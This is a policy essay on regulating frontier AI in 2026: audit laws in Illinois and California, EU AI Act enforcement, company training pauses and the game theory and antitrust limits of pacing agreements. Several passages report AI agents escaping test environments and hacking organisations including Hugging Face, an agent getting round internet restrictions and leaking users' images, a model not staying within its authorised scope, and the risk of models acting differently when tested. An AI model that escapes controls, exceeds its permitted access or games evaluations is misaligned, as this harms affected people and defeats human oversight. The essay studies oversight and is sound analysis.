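The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enrolled text of SB 315, requires an auditor with demonstrated competence and access to technical experts in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but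 the developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.

The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any important deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a copy of the report. The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so officials may have to judge a redaction without seeing the removed text.

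The audit has a gap much like the accord's. Each company writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous. The framework must cover certain subjects, among them the risks of using models inside the company, and the company must follow it, but a developer with a lax framework could still pass.

The act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the state, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company. The outside auditor isn't on this list, so an engineer who reports a concern to the auditor first may have less protection than one who goes straight to the attorney general.

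The fines are small, and only the attorney general can sue for them. One million dollars is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company the act covers, and about what Brundage and colleagues estimate for a single AAL-2 audit. Even if a company were certain to be fined the full $3 million, that is far less than the $70 million that the audit and a possible leak cost in the earlier inequality, which uses invented figures. On those figures, the fine alone would not persuade a company to accept an audit. Illinois has to rely on the damage that open lawbreaking does to a company's standing with customers, insurers and investors.

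The revenue threshold also exempts a developer that has raised billions from investors but sells little, even if its models are as capable as anyone's.

California's SB 813 addresses a different problem, the shortage of trustworthy auditors. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must write criteria for "independent verification organizations", covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also create procedures for suspending or removing them. Developers don't have to hire one. California's list of approved organizations could still be useful in Illinois, where auditors must be competent but the act creates no body to certify that they are. But the criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so some developers may have to choose an auditor before California has approved any.

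California's AB 1405, a bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as introduced in 2025, would have required auditors to enrol with the state before carrying out audits that state law requires. It would also have let the public report misconduct.

New York's law and California's earlier transparency law, SB 53, both rely on disclosure. Apart from the audit, the duties in Illinois are similar, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

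### Why OpenAI and Anthropic backed California's bills

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the California bills on auditors, possibly because they wanted the same rule for all their rivals. A mandatory audit would serve that aim, since delay puts a company at less of a disadvantage when more of its competitors are under the same rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the similar laws in California, New York and Illinois already amount to a national standard in practice. But SB 813 puts no duty on any developer, so a careful company that hires a designated auditor would still compete with one that hires nobody.

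Protection from lawsuits better explains the early drafts. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a version under which certification might have protected developers in civil cases about their models. The legislature dropped that idea. Under the final law, the fact that a company had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that its AI caused harm. That helps a company that expects to be sued, but much less than immunity would.

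The companies may also have hoped to head off something stricter. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework", and the history of an earlier bill fits this explanation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits of developers of the largest models. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic won amendments and then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. The governor vetoed the bill, and OpenAI later supported a voluntary audit in California.

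In Illinois, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments addressed concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others by clarifying who could audit, what the audit should cover and how to protect proprietary information. Lawmakers also moved the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits, but they kept the audit requirement. The changes seem to fit a company that expects an audit and wants to control the risk of leaks better than one whose only aim is to escape compulsory audits.

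On balance, the wish to avoid stricter laws explains OpenAI's support for SB 813 better than Anthropic's, and both companies had some reason to value the help the law offers in court. Because the law lets them refuse an auditor, their support for it is poor evidence that they would accept one they couldn't refuse.

### Can Washington override the states?

A federal law could replace these state laws with a single national rule, which might be stricter or much weaker. The Trump administration has tried to move in that direction since December 2025, when the president issued an executive order against state AI regulation. In March 2026 the White House urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators, specifying that the order did not authorize mandatory licensing. According to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development*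 (2026), Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft of that order because he didn't want to hinder American leadership in AI.

An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs Congress or a court victory to override one. A copy of the March framework from the White House (2026), archived on 1 July, still listed it as an unenacted proposal. Illinois and California passed their audit laws after the December order, which suggests that the order did little to deter them.

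The Illinois act lets a developer comply by meeting a designated federal standard instead, but only if that standard requires equivalent incident reports and independent audits. The accord could not qualify because it contains no duty to report incidents. If Congress passed a weak standard that expressly overrode state law, however, this clause could not keep the Illinois audit requirement in force.

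The next federal step may come early in 2027. Trump has created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The accord states that it may later make sense to turn its four steps into law.

### Investigations and lawsuits

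Regulators can also act under general laws that don't mention AI audits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, enforces consumer-protection and competition law. On 30 September, the day after the signing, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026). Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure can't have prompted it.

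The FTC has power over deceptive business practices and has long used it against companies that break their published privacy promises. It might do the same if a signatory of the accord falsely claimed to have had an independent audit. Illinois offers a more direct route, because its act forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. This ban applies before the audits start in 2028.

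California's lawsuit against OpenAI in November has a clearer link to the attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. He accused OpenAI of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the case proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal documents and make employees testify, which none of OpenAI's outside assessors can do.

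Lawsuits like this one give companies more reason to worry about what an auditor writes down. The Illinois act exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' notes that the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, but it leaves existing legal remedies intact, so someone who sues a developer could still ask a court for those documents.

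## The European Union: rules as the price of a market

The European Union can demand a frontier developer's internal documents without suing it first. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative there. OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse these terms only by giving up their customers in the EU's 27 countries.

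The EU's executive body, the European Commission, enforces the rules for these models through its AI Office. According to the Commission's press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, every developer must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them for dangers such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. They must reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

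The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in Illinois. Only five to fifteen companies worldwide have models above that threshold, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

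### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves open how a company should meet these duties, so thirteen independent experts wrote a voluntary Code of Practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

The Act lets a company do all its own testing, but a company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

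The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but gives a reluctant company an excuse. Even without the exceptions, the code calls only for an evaluation of a model, so a company could pass and still have the neglected internal tools that worry Brundage and colleagues.

Some 26 companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, though Google complained that Europe's AI rules could hold back innovation. Meta made a similar complaint about the code itself and refused to sign, arguing that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI". Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, and neither were the best-known Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

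Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It said it supported AI safety, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, but considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, as Outlook Business reported. Because xAI accepted the part that lets outsiders test its models but rejected the parts about its training data, copyright seems to have been a bigger obstacle for it than outside evaluation.

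The Commission promised signatories that it would focus enforcement on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect smaller fines. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must prove by other means that it meets them. By not signing, Meta kept its freedom to choose how to prove compliance but took on the risk that the Commission would reject its method.

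So far Meta seems to have faced few consequences for refusing to sign. The Commission has put the most public pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed.

### What the Commission can demand

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI offered it access to a new model, and Anthropic was under pressure to do the same with its Claude Mythos model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported that Anthropic had offered the agency access by June.

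Since 2 August the Commission has been able to compel companies to comply. It usually begins with a request for information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model itself, order the company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It can also have a model withdrawn or recalled. A company that breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million.

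The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation that took effect on 10 August, sets out the details of an evaluation. The Commission may ask for a model's source code and weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and the means to inspect and alter the model's state while using it. It can have all the access that the company gives its own employees, or more. It may also make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators do. This would help against the Volkswagen problem, because a company that can't watch the test will find it harder to tailor the model's behaviour to it.

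The Commission chooses the outside experts, and the company can only object. When the Commission judges the experts' independence, it considers whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. That could count against METR and Apollo, which know the companies best because they work inside them. However, the Commission can directly appoint members of its 60-person Scientific Panel. The panel includes Hjalmar Wijk of METR, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo.

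These powers go well beyond the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with their evaluators. If a company claims during proceedings that a document contains trade secrets, the Commission can demand a justification and overrule the claim. Outsiders may still learn less from an EU evaluation than from a METR report, because the Commission must keep genuine secrets confidential, while METR's purpose is to publish.

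The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it provisionally finds a breach, it may keep a model off the market as an interim measure. None of the American audit laws gives a regulator that power. This is a limit on release that applies only in the EU.

### From requests to threatened proceedings

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer hacking incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during security tests.

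The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported them on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Some requests covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data.

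The Commission's tone hardened in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall models, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. According to the German trade site etailment, the Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on the companies' word.

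In October it emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the hacking. Both had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

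On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not punished either company by then, and there was no report that it had ordered access to their models. Both companies have therefore shown that they will answer questions, but it is still unknown whether they would hand over model weights.

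They may have a good legal defence, because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the incidents happened during tests. But a Commission official argued that the Act begins to apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the escapes could also show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

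The second theory looks stronger, because it rests on a duty the companies already have and doesn't depend on the claim that an accident can turn an unreleased model into a product. But no court has ruled on either theory. If the companies won, the Commission would lose much of its authority over internal use, where these incidents happened.

### The largest fine against the loss of the market

Alphabet, Google's parent company, shows how large the fine could be. Its audited annual report for 2024 gives worldwide revenue of about $350 billion, including about $102 billion from Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A fine in 2026 would depend on a later year's turnover, but the 2024 figures are good enough for a comparison. The second company in the table is hypothetical. It sells only access to its AI models and makes a fifth of its sales in the EU.

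| | Alphabet, 2024 | Invented AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | $350 billion | $20 billion |
| Largest fine, at 3 per cent | $10.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Annual sales in the region | $102 billion (including many non-EU countries) | $4 billion |
| Share of a year's regional sales equal to the fine | About 10 per cent | 15 per cent |

For Google, the largest fine may well be a stronger threat than a ban on its most advanced model. Leaving Europe altogether would cost Alphabet far more than the fine, but a ban on the model would leave most of its search advertising and many other products in place. The ban would cost more than the fine only if it removed more than a tenth of Alphabet's sales in the region for a year, or a larger share of its sales in the EU alone.

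If the Commission banned its models, the AI company would lose nearly all its European sales, and after 55 days the lost sales would equal the largest fine. The company would lose less in profit, since it would save the cost of serving those customers. If that cost were half of revenue, the ban would take 110 days to do as much damage as the fine. For a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, a ban is still a much stronger threat than a fine. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of Veeam, a data-protection company, similarly expects orders to stop using a system to hurt more than fines.

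Actual fines may also be well below the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, as etailment noted. That is roughly 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. In September Google stopped favouring its other services in its search results. This suggests that a fine can change the behaviour of even a very rich company, although Google also had to expect further penalties if it did nothing.

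The earlier inequality multiplies the size of a punishment by its probability, and exclusion is much less likely than a fine. A ban would hurt European businesses that had built their products on the model, and the Commission would have to defend the ban to them. The Commission may also lack the staff for a long technical dispute. According to Agence Europe, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety in June.

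### Late launches and American pressure

Companies can pressure the EU in return by keeping their products out of Europe. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, about four months after releasing it in the United States and Britain. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 but didn't offer it in the EU until the following February. Meta went further in July 2024, telling Axios that it would withhold from the EU its next models that could handle images as well as text, and blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

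These cases are weak evidence about audits. The disputes over Bard and Meta's models were mainly about privacy law, and none of the three companies was refusing a safety inspection. Google and OpenAI also came to Europe within months, which suggests they didn't want to stay out of the market for long.

Italy provides a better test. In the spring of 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. Within a month, OpenAI had added privacy controls and an age check and restored the service. But those changes were easy to make, and a company might behave differently if it had to hand over its model weights to return.

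American pressure can also make enforcement politically harder. When the Commission confirmed the code in 2025, the American government accused it of forcing companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. These reports don't show that American pressure delayed the proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Commission fined Google despite Trump's complaints.

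Europe's access to the best models may not be entirely up to the companies. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that members of the European Parliament questioned Anthropic in July 2026 about American control over access to frontier models. If Washington blocked exports of a model, the Commission could no longer use access to the European market as leverage over its developer.

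### Do European rules travel?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules abroad the "Brussels effect". A company that sells worldwide often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest major market's rules everywhere than to run two versions of its business. The argument fits safety evaluation well, because once a developer has paid outsiders to test a model for the EU, the results are just as useful in California. Stronger defences against theft of the model's weights also protect the company everywhere. Developers seem to expect lasting rules in Europe. In September, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among those pressing for industry-led safety standards there, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

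EU limits on release are less likely to spread to other countries, because a company can easily offer a model in one country and block it in another. A strict limit might therefore give Europeans later or weaker models without changing what Americans can buy. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, accepts some of that loss. She said in AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But keeping a model off the European market would not stop its developer from using it in San Francisco to build the next one.

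## Pauses that depend on rivals pausing too

A company that accepts a capability limit can fall behind its rivals, and the non-disclosure clauses and secure rooms that make audits easier to accept do not reduce that risk. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped some of their own work in 2026, and by the end of the year both were calling for limits that would bind the whole industry.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for handling more dangerous models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. Under the new version, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant, and the exception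 applies in close races, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

### What the companies stopped

Most of the pauses came after the Hugging Face attack. The table draws on EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, a TechCrunch story relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), and a Reuters story in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The row on Anthropic's August pause comes from the company's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in OpenAI's internal tests. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model.

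| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | No outside check reported |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | No outside check reported |
| Anthropic, August | Its higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | No outside check reported |
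| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it trusted its new safeguards; no date given | No outside check reported |
| OpenAI, October | Planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Yes, because a release is public |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Possibly METR's staff inside the company |
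| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | No date given | Yes, because a release is public |

In every case the company made the decision itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early signs that its Astra model might cross the company's own "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. But OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume, according to a Guardian story relayed in The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. Smaller training runs continued throughout. Without a start date or a record of computing use, nobody outside could tell how much OpenAI had slowed down. METR and Redwood each had a researcher at the company until 11 August, but they were testing its monitoring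 of agents.

The September pause followed several more incidents. In one, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and used a public chatbot, which led to a leak of users' images. OpenAI says the pause hurt its competitive position but has not said by how much. Anthropic says no incident prompted its November delay, which freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. METR might be able to confirm that number.

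The companies also held back models that year because officials required it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had similar capabilities, so OpenAI had to postpone the model's general release and restrict access by tier. Both companies gave up sales without waiting for a rival to do the same, but the reported limits applied to release, not training.

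### Calls for a common pace

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no company would do so alone.

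In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September and called for a slower pace now. He worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps. First, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could verify any later promise to slow down. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels for this last step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

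Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well, but he did not want to halt training. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improving AI.

Altman immediately agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development. Musk also endorsed the essay but later said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Zuckerberg was less supportive, implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and noting that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV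 Bharat reported. A month earlier, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* had described Meta as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers commit to common limits and not cross them until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower scores are better, and a score of 10 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among ten equally likely options. Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a starting date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). 凤凰网 reported that he also conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. An inspector would therefore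 need other tests as well.

President Trump rejected all of this. He called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His refusal matters because Amodei's second step needs some help from the federal government and his third needs a great deal.

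### What staff can do

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei's essay appeared. He said the companies cared more about beating each other than about the safety of their products, according to ABC Color's *Altman afirma que "sería poco aconsejable" sacar OpenAI a bolsa* (2026). The timing suggests that his resignation added to the pressure, but Amodei gave other reasons for writing.

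The staff who signed the letter were putting pressure on Washington more than on their employers. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Amodei's sequel describes a quieter way for recruits to put pressure on AI companies. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. The story flatters Anthropic, but it is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. This pressure probably works best for practices that are easy to copy. A researcher who wants a long pause has no frontier developer to join instead, because none has promised to stop alone. Resigning also leaves the company with one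 fewer cautious employee.

### A game with two companies

In the opening section's inequality, the share of rivals under a rule was fixed. But in a race, each company's choice depends on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause or race, with the invented payoffs below (higher is better).

| A company's choice | Payoff if its rival pauses | Payoff if its rival races |
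|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with a penalty *F* detected with probability *d* | 4 − *dF* | 1 − *dF* |
| Race, with less to gain from racing alone | 2 | 1 |

With no penalty, each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the name to the AI race in July. Promising to pause doesn't help, because each company gains by breaking its promise.

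The penalty lowers the payoff from racing by *dF* on average. Once *dF* is greater than 1, each company does better by pausing whether its rival pauses or races, so neither has to trust the other. If inspectors catch a quarter of violations, the penalty must exceed 4, which is as much as a company gets from racing while its rival pauses. If they catch four-fifths, it need only exceed 1.25.

In the last row, there is no penalty and the lone racer's payoff falls to 2. A company might value racing alone this little if it feared losing control of the model it would build. It then does best to copy its rival, pausing if the rival pauses and racing if the rival races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Both companies pausing and both racing are stable outcomes, and good information can determine which one occurs. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, it can expect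 3*p* from pausing and 1 + *p* from racing, so it pauses when *p* is above one half. Even a weak penalty helps. With *dF* at 0.5, the company pauses when *p* is above one quarter.

But a pause holds only if both companies see the race this way. If one company would get a payoff of 2 from racing alone and the other would get 4, the second will race whatever the first does. The first expects this, so it races too.

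The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute whose model also includes the gap between the players and the size of the winner's advantage. In one of its four outcomes, called "Trust", both players would like to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. When the winner's advantage is very large, an agreement makes sense in fewer cases, so a government that believes the winner takes everything will be hard to reassure.

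Real companies also choose more than once, so they can respond to a breach by racing in the next round. If a company in the original game values each round at a fraction δ of the one before, it keeps to the pause when δ is at least one third, because getting 4 once and 1 in every later round is then worth no more than getting 3 in every round. The threat of retaliation works only if a company that sees a breach can still catch up. If Amodei is right about how fast AI will soon improve itself, a company that cheats could get too far ahead for retaliation to matter.

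### Which game do the companies think they are in?

Anthropic's statements fit more than one version of this problem. In June it argued that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories joined and could credibly show that they had, which describes an assurance game, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. In September, however, Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace AI was regulation covering every American frontier company, including those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. A government needs a penalty to bind such companies.

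OpenAI's proposals assume that assurance about what rivals will do is enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that common standards would keep more cautious companies from falling behind, but they didn't explain how the standards would be enforced. Altman also told Fortune in September that companies shouldn't train models without a strong case that they can control them. Taken literally, that rule would require OpenAI to hold off training when it lacked such a case, even if its rivals went ahead.

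Musk's remark implies that research is a prisoner's dilemma, in which he expects everyone to keep going, but it leaves some room for restraint over releases. Zuckerberg seems to see no dilemma. If he would rather everyone raced than everyone paused, assurances that rivals will pause won't persuade Meta to stop, and only a penalty could.

Anthropic has gone beyond statements and accepted some delays by itself. It adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, roughly a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended. It also postponed pretraining by six weeks or more without asking rivals to match it. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so six weeks could represent nearly twelve weeks of progress at the unassisted rate. A company evidently doesn't lose everything by pausing briefly, contrary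 to what the zero in the table suggests. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies could assure each other that they will pause by signing an agreement, but this could violate the Sherman Act, the American competition law that prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, which the law firm Holland & Knight wrote for companies considering such arrangements, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation. Arguing that the slowdown was meant to protect the public may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from a society of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would endanger the public.

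The first lawsuit came on 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of other subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down, mainly through public statements on 12 September, and that subscribers will get less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They do not object to a company slowing down alone. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google made ‘illegal’ agreement on AI slowdown* adds that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

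The claim looks weak on the reported facts. Several executives praised an essay, but they set no limit or date, and the pauses that followed came at different times for different reasons. A signed commitment to Pachocki's common limits would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for the talks it was already holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those talks seemed to be about safety cooperation, not a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which relays Bloomberg. Both men may be right, because comparing safety methods carries far less legal risk for competitors than agreeing on when to train.

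Existing law gives only partial protection. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. It would help after an incident like the Hugging Face attack. As reported, it covers sharing information but not agreements to build more slowly. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller companies fear that even this kind of protection would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

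A limit set by Congress would avoid most of the problem. Companies would be obeying a statute, so they wouldn't need a deal with their rivals, and the statute could set the penalty needed to solve the prisoner's dilemma. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation may be a good place to start, although the group's long-term plan puts international coordination first. An industry standards body, which the companies have also discussed, would be quicker to set up. According to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, Altman reportedly told staff that creating one could not depend on the US government taking the lead. But without a legal exemption, a body that set limits on training would face the same antitrust risk as the companies.

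The Democrats' victories in November's midterm elections make a statute more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### Would limits protect the leaders?

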